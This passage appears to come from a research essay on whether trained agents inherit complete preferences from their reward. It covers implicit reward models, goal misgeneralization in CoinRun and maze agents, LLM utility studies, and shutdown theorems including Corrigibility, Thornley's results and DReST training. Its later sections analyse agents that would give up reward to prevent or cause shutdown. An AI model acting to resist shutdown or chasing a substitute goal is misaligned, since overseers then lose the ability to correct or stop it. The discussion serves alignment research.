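Because the relative probability recovers the reward in the ideal case, researchers call a model trained with DPO an *implicit reward model*. An explicit reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single score for the whole answer. Both can learn from the same comparisons.

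Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models on one dataset and tested them on that dataset and five others. Both kinds did about equally well on the training dataset. On the other five, the explicit models were more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, although the difference in accuracy averaged only 3% and never exceeded 7%.

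A larger gap appears in Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, which used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After training on general chat, the two kinds picked the preferred answer this often:

| Test | Implicit (relative probability) | Explicit (separate score) |
|---|---|---|
| New examples from the same dataset | 64.6% | 75.2% |
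| The same answers, paraphrased or translated | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| Mathematics and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |

All the implicit results are above chance, so the relative probabilities contained some of the ranking. They even did better than the explicit scores on mathematics and code, but they depended heavily on wording. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer four phrases expressing agreement with a statement over four expressing disagreement, and both kinds learned this perfectly. When the researchers reworded the phrases, the explicit models were still right every time. The implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, because learning to prefer the original phrases of agreement had made them prefer the reworded phrases of disagreement.

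This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one. If training makes one word more likely at some point in an answer, other words must become less likely there, including words with the same meaning. An explicit reward model instead scores its internal representation of the whole answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings.

Razin and colleagues prove a stronger result for one-token answers, assuming that training leaves the model's internal representations unchanged. If two answers never appear in the training data, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model throughout training, even if the reward clearly separates them. The model therefore learns nothing from training about how to rank such answers. Real answers are longer and share tokens, so some of the ranking can carry over to answers missing from the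 training data, as the table shows.

A different experiment provides the best evidence that a model can rank answers it never gives. Razin and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of correct and incorrect routes, where a correct route was a Hamiltonian cycle, which visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. On new networks, the model's relative probabilities ranked the correct route first 99.3% of the time. When asked to produce a route, it never produced a correct one, even for the networks it had trained on.

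These findings are compatible because relative probability measures the change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model finds a correct route once in a billion attempts. If training made every correct route 1,000 times as likely relative to the incorrect ones, the model would still succeed no more than about once in a million attempts. The ranking in this experiment has only two levels, correct and incorrect, so it doesn't show whether the model could rank one incorrect route above another.

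Relative probabilities are also harder to learn than a separate score. An explicit reward model can wait until the answer is complete. A language model has to express the reward one token at a time, so the right adjustment to each token depends on what the reference model would probably write next. Shi and colleagues give the exact rule, which we can apply to the three-choice example with $\beta = 1$:

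1. If the reference model goes left or right with equal probability at every move, the ideal trained model starts by going left 67% of the time.
2. Suppose we change the reference model in one state only, so that after a first move to the left it goes right 99% of the time.
3. The ideal trained model now starts by going left only 19% of the time, because a left start rarely leads to LLL unless the model departs a long way from its reference.

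The returns and the reference model's first move are the same in both cases, but the ideal preference at the first move reverses. A ranking of first moves based on these probabilities would reflect both the reward and the reference model's behavior.

This mixing makes learning less efficient. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers where the reward depends on only $k$ of the $d$ features that describe an answer. DPO's error after $n$ comparisons is at least proportional to $d/n$, while the best method for learning a separate reward achieves about $(k \ln d)/n$. With 1,000 features, of which 10 matter, the second error is about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants. In experiments with GPT-2 Large, an old model with 774 million parameters, separate reward learning also did better when comparisons were scarce. So even where the formula implies a complete ranking, a real model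 may need far more data to learn it than its developers have.

### Asking models to compare wrong answers

Most of these tests pair good answers with bad ones. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) exam
ines the lower end of the ranking directly. It takes answers from Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, discards the correct ones, and tests whether models can tell which of two wrong answers is closer to right.

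This requires an independent measure of how wrong an answer is. For a quiz with three blanks, the researchers counted the correct blanks. For finding the shortest route through a network, they measured how much longer the proposed route was than the shortest one. For biographies, they used the share of facts that Wikipedia supported. For commonsense questions, they used a plausibility score from another model.

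Averaged over the models, ranking answers by raw probability put the less wrong one first 56.6% of the time, when the researchers kept only the tenth of pairs with the largest differences. When they asked models to compare two answers directly, and discarded judgments that changed when the answers were swapped, the models chose the less wrong answer 56.4% of the time. Asking models to score each answer worked better, at 61.9%, again for the tenth of pairs with the largest score differences. The best judge, GPT-4o, reached 70.9% this way. Picking the longer answer did slightly worse than chance, so length doesn't explain the models' success.

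These models could therefore rank wrong answers, but only roughly. They often gave the same score to two answers that were not equally wrong, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers included those pairs. As in the bandit example, answers that differed a lot were much easier to rank than answers that differed a little.

GPT-4o was also much worse at ranking its own wrong answers. On the quiz, its scores correctly ranked 79% of pairs of Llama's wrong answers and 84% of GPT-3.5's, but only 40% of its own. This makes sense if the false beliefs that led to a wrong answer also affect how the model scores it. The result also means we can't assume a model is better at ranking the answers it gives more often.

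The researchers then used DPO to train Llama 3 8B only on pairs of wrong answers. Its share of correct answers rose by 4.5 percentage points on average. On the shortest-route task, training on Llama's own wrong answers, scored by GPT-4o, raised the share from 14% to 29%, while training on correct answers paired with wrong ones raised it only to 15%. On the quiz, however, pairs of wrong answers raised the share from 56% to 58%, while pairs that included correct answers raised it to 81%.

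Training on these pairs helped, but the model doesn't seem to have improved by learning the ranking of wrong answers and extending it upward. Yao and colleagues found no significant link between the accuracy of the rankings they trained on and the gain in correct answers. On the shortest-route task, replacing GPT-4o's scores with the true ranking reduced the gain, and the model ended at 18%.

A model's ability to compare wrong answers may come mostly from knowing the subject. In the same study, models that were better at a task also tended to be better at judging wrong answers to it. If the ability does come from subject knowledge, a model that correctly says which of two answers is better gives only weak evidence of what the reward taught it. The evidence is even weaker when the options are outcomes that never came up in training.

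### When every failure earns the same

None of these experiments covers the newer models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes its tests. But if the reward is pass-or-fail and developers keep the penalty, the formula predicts that training will leave the relative odds of any two failing answers unchanged, as natural policy gradient did with such rewards.

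Suppose one failing program has a single misplaced comma and another is gibberish, and the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the first. After ideal training, the model is still 1,000 times as likely to write the first, so its raw probabilities rank the near miss far above the gibberish, as most people would. But the two programs' probabilities relative to the reference model are equal, which correctly shows that the reward never distinguished them. If we asked the trained model which program was better, it would probably choose the near miss, but it could not have learned that preference from how this reward ranks the two programs.

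## What decides a choice that was never trained on

Suppose someone blocks the last left turn in the three-choice example after training, so LLL is no longer available. The "always left" agent goes left twice and then has to go right. It ends up with LLR, which returns 3, when RLL would have returned 7.

An agent that could see the block from the start might do better, but the start would then look different from anything it met in training, and none of the reward it earned depended on what it would do there. It would still have to choose a direction, and its choice would depend on what it was like before training, which situations its network treats as similar, and which features were correlated with reward during training.

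### Two rules with the same winner

Suppose an agent searches mazes for colored shapes. A red cross earns 10, a red ring 6, a blue cross 3 and a blue ring nothing. Every training maze contains a red cross and one other object, and the agent can take only one of them. It scores each object by adding one number if the object is red and another if it is a cross, then takes the object with the higher score. Here are two rules it could end up with:

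| Object | Reward | Color rule (red 3, cross 1) | Shape rule (red 1, cross 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Red ring | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Blue cross | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue ring | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both rules take the red cross in every training maze, so they earn the same reward. If there is no red cross, the color rule picks the red ring over the blue cross, and the shape rule does the opposite. The red ring has the higher reward, but both rules would still be perfect in training if we swapped the 6 and the 3.

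Suppose that each success with a red cross raises both numbers until they add up to 4, and that the network picks up shape three times as fast as color. An agent that starts from zero ends with 1 for red and 3 for cross, so it follows the shape rule. But if an earlier task has already taught the agent to give 3 points for red, the two numbers have to rise by only 1 in total. The agent ends with 3.25 for red and 0.75 for cross, so it takes the red ring.

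This leaves out what the agent learns by trying the other objects early in training. As the bandit examples showed, the agent can retain some ranking of those objects, though often a poor one.

The choice of training tasks matters too. If the winners were red objects in a dozen different shapes, every success would add to the number for red, but only a twelfth of the successes would add to the number for any one shape. The agent would probably learn to go for red things in general. If the reward is also higher for red things in general, the agent will rank new objects in much the same order as the reward does.

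### Maze agents without their goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar experiment. They trained agents to find one kind of object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Reaching it gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, drawn from 24 kinds that included a new color and two new shapes, and recorded which one it reached first. For an agent trained on a single object, only 23 of the 276 possible pairs include that object, so the other 253 test what the agent chooses when that object is absent.

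Although nothing in training constrained these choices, the agents came close to following a single ranking. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on three quarters of the pairs and used the scores to predict the agents' choices in the rest. Excluding near ties, their predictions of which object an agent would reach more often were correct for 89.73% of those remaining pairs, on average over nearly 300 agents.

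This ranking can't be the reward's ranking, because an agent trained on red crosses gets no reward for any other object, so all the other objects are tied.

The ranking mostly follows resemblance to the training goal, and some features count for more than others. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Brown and Young fitted a model of how training creates these preferences. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on a goal $g$, the model implies that another object $x$ ends up with this fraction of the goal's value:

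$$\frac{V(x)}{V(g)} = \frac{x^{\top} M g}{g^{\top} M g}$$

Here $x$ and $g$ list the objects' colors and shapes, and $M$ is a table of fitted similarities between features. With the fitted numbers, training on red crosses gives a blue cross 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond 29%.

Earlier training mattered as well. An agent that learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses kept its preference for blue things and diamonds. An agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses came to value crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses. The formula suggests that this happens because a red cross already has 42% of its final value after training on red diamonds, which leaves less to learn about crosses. The agent that began with 3 points for red also had less left to learn.

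The fitted model correctly predicted the preferred object from an agent's training history alone in 79% of pairs with a clear preference. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 72%. The experiment covers one network design and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training history. Because the losing objects never earned different rewards, we can't tell whether the agents would have kept a graded ranking if those rewards had differed.

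### When the winner comes apart

In other experiments, the reward does distinguish the remaining options, and the agent picks the wrong one. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

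Their best-known case is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 and nothing else earns anything. The researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, so the winning option in training was a coin at the end of the level. In the tests, they put the coin somewhere else, and the agent had to choose between getting the coin and going to the end without it. The first option earns 10 and the second earns 0, but the agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

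The agent still picked up many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also found that the agent's policy, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward, had learned different things. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got that far, leaving the position its critic valued most. A ranking inferred from the critic would therefore have predicted the wrong choice.

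In another of their tests, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, with no yellow line available. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Both groups used the same training algorithm, but this agent followed color while most of Brown and Young's agents followed shape.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute for the real goal when the substitute is simpler or comes up more often. They rewarded one agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training, chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When they reversed this, the agent took detours to collect keys it had no use for.

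More varied training often fixes the problem, but the variation has to separate the right features. In CoinRun, the original 100,000 training levels differed in many ways, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Placing it at random in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000, greatly improved the agent's behavior in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

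*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines how much training levels must vary to rule out a substitute goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. The paper proves that training can end with a policy that pursues the substitute perfectly if the two goals call for different behavior in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training levels. For example, if training gets within 2% of the best return and only 1% of levels separate cheese from the corner where it usually lies, an agent that always runs to the corner can meet the stopping condition. The theorem does not show that training will produce such an agent.

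In the experiments, agents given standard training did pursue the substitute, until levels that distinguished the substitute from the real goal made up about 10% of the total in two of the environments and about 1% in the third.

They also studied training that concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that ignores the cheese does worst in exactly the levels where the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains on more of them. In theory, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best result under this kind of training is also within $\varepsilon$ of optimal for any mixture of the available levels. In practice, such methods worked in the cheese-in-the-corner task when 1% of levels were separating levels, while standard training needed about 10%. The methods did worse when they estimated the shortfall badly.

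These methods work by training the agent on the missing choices, which is possible only if someone can create those levels and reward the agent correctly in them.

### How classifiers rank the wrong labels

Image classifiers are a simpler case because their training treats all wrong labels alike. A classifier gives each possible label a probability, and training usually minimizes $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. Swapping the probabilities of two wrong labels doesn't change this loss.

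Yet a trained classifier does rank the wrong labels, as *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) pointed out. It may assign only a tiny probability to a picture of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it assigns to a carrot. The ranking comes from what the images look like, so it can differ between two pictures of the same handwritten digit. A classifier that is almost certain both pictures show a 2 might rate 3 a thousand times as likely as 7 for one picture, and do the reverse for the other.

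This ranking contains information. Hinton and colleagues trained a small network to match a large network's probabilities, adjusted so that the small probabilities counted for more. The small network made 74 errors on the test digits, compared with 146 for a small network trained only on the correct labels and 67 for the large network. In another run, they removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they raised its general tendency to answer "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" when shown other digits.

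If we took "BMW" off the list of labels, the classifier would presumably choose "garbage truck" over "carrot", and most people would approve. But it would make the same choice even if its designer thought "garbage truck" was the worse mistake, because training penalized both mistakes equally.

The bottom of such a ranking may mean very little. Hinton and colleagues note that training barely constrains the scores of the least likely labels, so those scores could be very noisy. When the small network was much too small to learn everything, giving those scores less weight improved its performance.

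### Using an inferred reward in a changed environment

We might try to predict an agent's choice in a new situation by first inferring its reward. Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues shows that this can fail badly when an environment's dynamics change, meaning that some actions lead to states with different probabilities than before.

Take the earlier action that leads to state A or state B with equal probability, where rewards of 4 and 0 fit the agent's policy just as well as rewards of 1 and 3. Suppose that in a new environment, the same action leads to A three quarters of the time. The two pairs no longer have the same average, and other pairs differ far more:

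| Reward for A | Reward for B | Average in the old environment | Average in the new environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 198 | −194 | 2 | 100 |
| −202 | 206 | 2 | −100 |

The theorem generalizes this. Suppose we assign any number to each action in each state. Then some reward function has the same average as the true one for every action in the old environment, but its average in the new environment equals the assigned number for every action whose effects have changed. Even a small change in effects is enough, such as a probability shifting from 50% to 51%.

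The result depends on two assumptions. First, the reward can depend on the state an action leads to, because otherwise we couldn't redistribute reward between A and B. Second, the data doesn't distinguish between rewards with the same averages. The second assumption holds for anything we could calculate from a table of Q-values, including an optimal policy or a Boltzmann-rational one.

The theorem is about inferred rewards, and it shows only that a very wrong reward can fit the data. A method that favored simple rewards would be unlikely to choose 198 and −194. The theorem also doesn't establish what an agent trained on the true reward would do in the new environment.

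Removing the optimal action is often a change of this kind. If someone locks the door to a prize, trying the door now has a different effect, so an inferred reward could make pushing on the locked door look like the best or the worst thing to do. If the other actions still have the same effects, knowing all the old Q-values would still determine the average rewards for those actions, but knowing the optimal policy wasn't enough to determine them even before the change.

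### Language models and unfamiliar outcomes

Researchers can easily offer a language model choices that never came up in training, and such choices have seemed to reveal surprisingly orderly preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. For each model, they fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation, and checked how well the utilities predicted the model's choices.

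The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of random triples of options formed a cycle, in which a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. The utilities also partly predicted answers to open questions. On questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

But a ranking can be coherent without matching the training reward's ranking, and some of these preferences look nothing like what a developer would reward. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also found that larger models had more similar utilities, and they suggest that this comes from overlapping pre-training data, the text that models learn from before any reward training. They raise the possibility that models develop utilities that don't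 follow simple rewards. So their evidence gives little support to the inheritance claim, even if we accept all their findings about coherence.

Others have questioned this coherence. Mazeika and colleagues told the models to answer only "A" or "B", which forces a choice even if the model has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also let 24 models answer that they preferred both options equally or that it depended, and they gave one of these neutral answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. "It depends" may just mean that the question left out something important, but it doesn't rank the two options.

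Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took 100 outcomes, mostly from the same list, and wrote seven versions of each, from the least to the most desirable. They then compared each version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. Three sizes of GPT-5.4 met this standard in the following share of comparisons:

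| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting the models reason first helped a lot, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one. The test is demanding because a single small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. A model could fail it often and still rank very different outcomes consistently. The results therefore don't flatly contradict *Utility Engineering*, but they suggest that the fine detail of the fitted rankings is unreliable.

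Even a reliable ranking of outcomes might have little effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices and found that the utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices between similar outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome only 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

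The models could write better or worse. When the prompt urged them to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. When a win would fund something harmful, judges preferred the model's text to one written with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. By Thornley's definition, these models still have the preferences they showed in the pairwise choices, because the definition concerns only what they would choose. But those preferences may not guide the rest of their behavior.

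*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made the choices more consequential by having 20 models pick one of two tasks and then start work on it. Some of the models' preferences match what developers train for. Models preferred questions where they could be especially helpful and avoided those where an answer might cause harm. Other preferences are harder to explain this way. Models tended to choose the shorter version of a tedious task, such as sorting words alphabetically, although developers often reward them for doing such work. They ranked real estate tasks near the bottom. Nearly all of them most preferred questions that invited the kind of text they produce when told to write whatever they want.

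Wang and colleagues conclude that many of these preferences don't come from the training objectives. That seems plausible, but the reward might explain more than it appears to. Training scores a model's answers to the tasks it gets and usually doesn't let the model choose among tasks. But some tasks earn higher scores on average, and a model might come to prefer those. For example, the models strongly avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. If raters mark down unwelcome answers, those questions would have earned less reward in training. To test this, we would need the training scores, so that we could compare the average for each kind of task with how often the model chooses it.

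## What follows for claims that trained agents have complete preferences

A model's preference for one task over another is still a preference even if it didn't come from the model's reward. So a trained agent could have complete preferences even if the inheritance claim is false. The theorems about shutdown assume that the agent's preferences are complete, not that they were inherited from the reward.

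### What the shutdown theorems assume and conclude

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) considers an agent that acts, sees whether its programmers press a shutdown button, and then acts again. The agent maximizes expected utility, so its preferences are complete by assumption. It gets utility from its ordinary goal if nobody presses the button, and a fixed amount of utility for shutting down if somebody does. *Corrigibility* proves that if this fixed amount is too low, the agent will give up some utility to make a press less likely, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some utility to make a press more likely.

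For example, suppose the agent's ordinary work is worth 10 and the programmers press the button half the time. By doing slightly worse work, worth 9, the agent can lower the chance of a press to 10% or raise it to 90%. It leaves the button alone only if the payoff for shutting down is between 7.75 and 10.25. If interfering reduces the value of the work only to 9.9, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025.

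In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proves three theorems that don't require the agent to maximize expected utility. The first also doesn't assume complete preferences. It states that an agent that meets six conditions on how it handles options and probabilities will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects when the button stays unpressed, and to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

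When Thornley asks how often an agent will have such a preference, he assumes in his second theorem that its preferences are complete, transitive and unaffected by what other options are available. If the agent lacks a preference between two options, improving or worsening either one then creates a preference. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and always prefers more facts when the shutdown time is the same. It can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairings of an early shutdown with a late one.

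The third theorem also assumes completeness, and it concerns patience. Suppose an agent will give up one fact today to discover two more tomorrow. It prefers three facts today and five tomorrow to four today and three tomorrow, and it prefers four today and three tomorrow to five today and one tomorrow. Completeness requires it to rank four today and three tomorrow against four today and then shutdown, or to be indifferent between them. If it prefers to continue or is indifferent, it must prefer three today and five tomorrow to four today and then shutdown, so it would give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. If it prefers shutdown, it must prefer four today and then shutdown to five today and one tomorrow, so it would give up a fact today to cause shutdown tomorrow.

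Thorstad objects that these results describe an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A shutdown request could be evidence that continuing would be disastrous, and an agent that cares about avoiding disasters might then want to stop. This objection applies to the step from the theorems to catastrophe and doesn't affect whether trained agents have complete preferences.

### Thornley's argument from optimal policies

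Thornley gives a short argument that ordinary training may produce complete preferences:

1. In a Markov decision process, the agent can always tell which state it is in.
2. Every such process has a deterministic optimal policy.
3. An agent trained to optimality may therefore choose one particular action deterministically in each state.
4. On the behavioral definition, such an agent has complete preferences.

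This argument doesn't rely on the inheritance claim. It would hold even if the agent's choices among the losing options were unrelated to their rewards.

The word "may" in step 3 is necessary because an optimal policy can randomize between options that tie. Thornley mentions a coffee-fetching agent that picks at random between two identical cups, which nothing in training penalizes. But for pairs of options that training offers, optimality limits preferential gaps. Suppose an optimal agent picks at random between X and Y, and between X and Y+, but always takes Y+ over Y. Randomizing is optimal only between options with equal returns, so all three must tie. A reward in a fully observed task can therefore permit a gap among options it scores equally, but it can't require one.

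The step from 3 to 4 needs more support, because an agent can choose deterministically in each state without having a deterministic choice for every pair of trajectories. In the three-choice example, the task offers a direct choice between two trajectories for only four of the 28 pairs. The conclusion follows only if the agent would also choose deterministically from each of the other 24 pairs when offered it.

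A neural network produces an output for any input it can read, including inputs unlike anything in its training. So if the agent always takes the action with the highest score, and the scores never tie exactly, it has a definite response to every pair of options we can describe to it.

Whether a model's preferences count as complete can depend on how an engineer runs it. A language model that always writes its most probable token chooses deterministically. If the engineer samples from its probabilities instead, any answer can appear, so the behavioral definition, read strictly, implies that the model has no preference between any two answers. In practice we need a threshold, such as counting a choice as a preference if the agent makes it at least 95% of the time.

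### Definite choices, transitive choices and the reward's choices

A trained agent has complete preferences if it makes a definite choice from every pair of options. This claim is easy to confuse with two stronger ones, that the agent's choices are also transitive, and that they are transitive and agree with the reward.

Complete preferences need not be transitive or agree with the reward, as the three-choice example shows. If "always left" is optimal in every state, that settles 12 of the 28 pairs. Suppose the agent gets those 12 right and also makes a definite choice in the other 16. It can do this in $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ ways, all of which are complete because the agent has a preference in every pair. Only 315 of them are transitive, and only one agrees with the reward on every pair.

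One of the 315 orderings is alphabetical. An agent that takes whichever available trajectory comes first alphabetically goes left in every state, which is optimal. Its preferences are complete and transitive, but it chooses LLR, which returns 3, over RLL, which returns 7. Its preferences match the reward ordering on all 12 pairs that optimality settles but on only four of the other 16.

An agent can also have complete preferences without ranking its options at all. Suppose a delivery robot compares routes on three features and takes whichever route is better on at least two of them:

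| Route | Reward | Speed | Safety | Fuel saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

In training, the robot always chooses between W and one other route. It always takes W, so it gets the most reward possible. If W is closed, it takes A over B because A is faster and uses less fuel, B over C because B is faster and safer, and C over A because C is safer and uses less fuel. The robot makes a definite choice from every pair, so its preferences have no gaps. Yet no ranking, from this reward or any other, could match all three of those choices.

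Optimal behavior doesn't rank the options below the best one. This refutes the claim that a trained agent inherits complete preferences from its reward ordering, but the agent's preferences could still be complete. They are complete if the agent follows a deterministic rule that covers every pair of options, whatever it was trained on.

The shutdown theorems don't require agreement with the reward either. They do require transitivity, so they don't apply to the robot whose choices go in a circle. That isn't very reassuring, since such an agent could still reliably choose late shutdown over early shutdown in many pairs. Transitivity may also be common in practice. Thornley uses it as an example of a condition so simple that training can very plausibly instill it, and the maze agents described earlier came close to following a single ranking even though their reward didn't distinguish the losing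 objects.

### An unranked pair is not a preferential gap

If training never ranked two options, it also doesn't follow that the agent has a preferential gap between them and that the theorems that assume completeness therefore don't apply. Whether the agent has a gap depends on what it would do if someone offered it the pair and then improved one of the options.

Consider an agent rewarded for each fact it discovers. Its best option in training is always a long trajectory with six facts, and every other option, short or long, loses. Here are three rules it might have learned, and what each would do if the six-fact option were missing:

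| Rule | Short with 3 facts, or long with 3 | Short with 3, or long with 4 | Short with 4, or long with 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most facts | Random | Long | Short |
| Take the longest, then the most facts | Long | Long | Long |
| Take six facts if possible, otherwise pick a length at random | Random | Random | Random |

All three rules earn the same reward in training, but only the third produces a gap in the agent's preferences. An agent following the first rule is indifferent between the trajectories with three facts each, and adding one more fact to either would end that indifference. The second rule ignores the number of facts unless the lengths are equal, so an agent following it would choose late shutdown every time. The agent could easily learn this second rule, because the winning trajectory in training was always long.

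Noise in an agent's choices can also look like a gap in its preferences. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\lambda = 1$ values a short trajectory at 1.5, a long one at 0 and an improved long one at 3. If we say the agent prefers one option to another only when it chooses it at least 95% of the time, it prefers the improved long trajectory to the original, which it passes over 95.3% of the time. But it counts as having no preference between the short trajectory and either long one, because it chooses the higher-valued option only about 82% of the time. This is the same pattern as pistachio, mint and mint choc chip, but the agent has a single value for each option and follows those values imperfectly. We can tell because improving the long trajectory lowers the agent's chance of taking the short one from 82% to 18%, and a larger improvement would end the apparent gap.

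Even the agent with a real gap in the table wouldn't be safe. It still prefers the long trajectory with six facts to every short one, so it has a reason to avoid early shutdown when it has the most to gain. If it picked a length at random in that case, it would lose reward, and ordinary training would correct it. Gaps among the lower-reward trajectories are therefore not enough to avoid the theorems' conclusion. The agent also has to lack a preference between the best long trajectory and the short ones.

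Another mistake is to assume that an agent is equally likely to choose either option in an unranked pair. Thorstad makes this criticism of a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. The theorem assumes that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behavior in its training states. Its predictions for new states therefore depend on how many reward functions favor each action, and more of them can favor avoiding shutdown than accepting it. Thorstad replies that agents learn general features of situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino snake either. The experiments on untrained choices support his view that resemblance matters, but they also show that an agent may generalize from the wrong feature.

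### Training the gap directly

Thornley proposes deliberately training agents to lack some preferences, so that they have *preferences only between same-length trajectories*, or POST. Such an agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length, but it lacks a preference between any two of different lengths, no matter how much one of them is improved.

His own argument implies that ordinary training in a fully observed task won't require this, so he gives up the assumption that the agent can always tell which state it is in. In some tasks where the agent can't, every optimal policy randomizes. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, construct a task of this kind. The agent moves around a small grid collecting coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid several times in a row, and it earns less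 if it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The paper calls this scheme Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,N-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the $\lambda$ that sets an agent's randomness. $N$ is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose its current length, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and $m$ is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short trajectory and the best long one earn the same before the discount.

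Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths and two rounds, and the agent always collects the best coins for the length it chooses. It earns 1 in the first round, then about 0.95 in the second if it picks the same length again or about 1.05 if it switches. An agent that could remember the first round would alternate, and its choice in each round would be deterministic. Choosing at random is optimal only if the agent can't tell the rounds apart. In that case, flipping a coin each time earns about 2.00 on average, compared with 1.95 for always picking the same length.

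More generally, Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this reward over more than one round chooses each length equally often and collects as many coins as possible for each length. They trained simple agents with a policy gradient method, because standard versions of methods like Q-learning can't learn a policy that randomizes. The agents learned both parts of the behavior.

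We can use a small improvement to check that this is a gap. In one of the grids, the best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short trajectory and 3 on a long one. If we raise the 3 to a 4, $m$ also rises, so the best long trajectory still earns the same as the best short one, and the agent should still choose each length with equal probability. But if coins worth 3 and 4 are both within reach on a long trajectory, and the agent has time for only one, it should always take the 4.

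DReST is a counterexample to the claim that a numerical reward can't produce incomplete preferences, at least on the behavioral definition. It gives every series of rounds a number, so it ranks them completely, but the trained agent lacks a preference between some trajectories within a single round.

### What happened outside the training distribution

In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues, whose work Thorstad discusses, tested DReST on larger agents, including two open language models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Every training prompt offered the best and worst short trajectories and the best and worst long ones. After training on 2,048 prompts, the models chose between the best short and best long options almost evenly on new kinds of task. Qwen's probability of choosing a long trajectory fell from 0.995 to 0.487, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502.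 Both models almost never chose the worst options.

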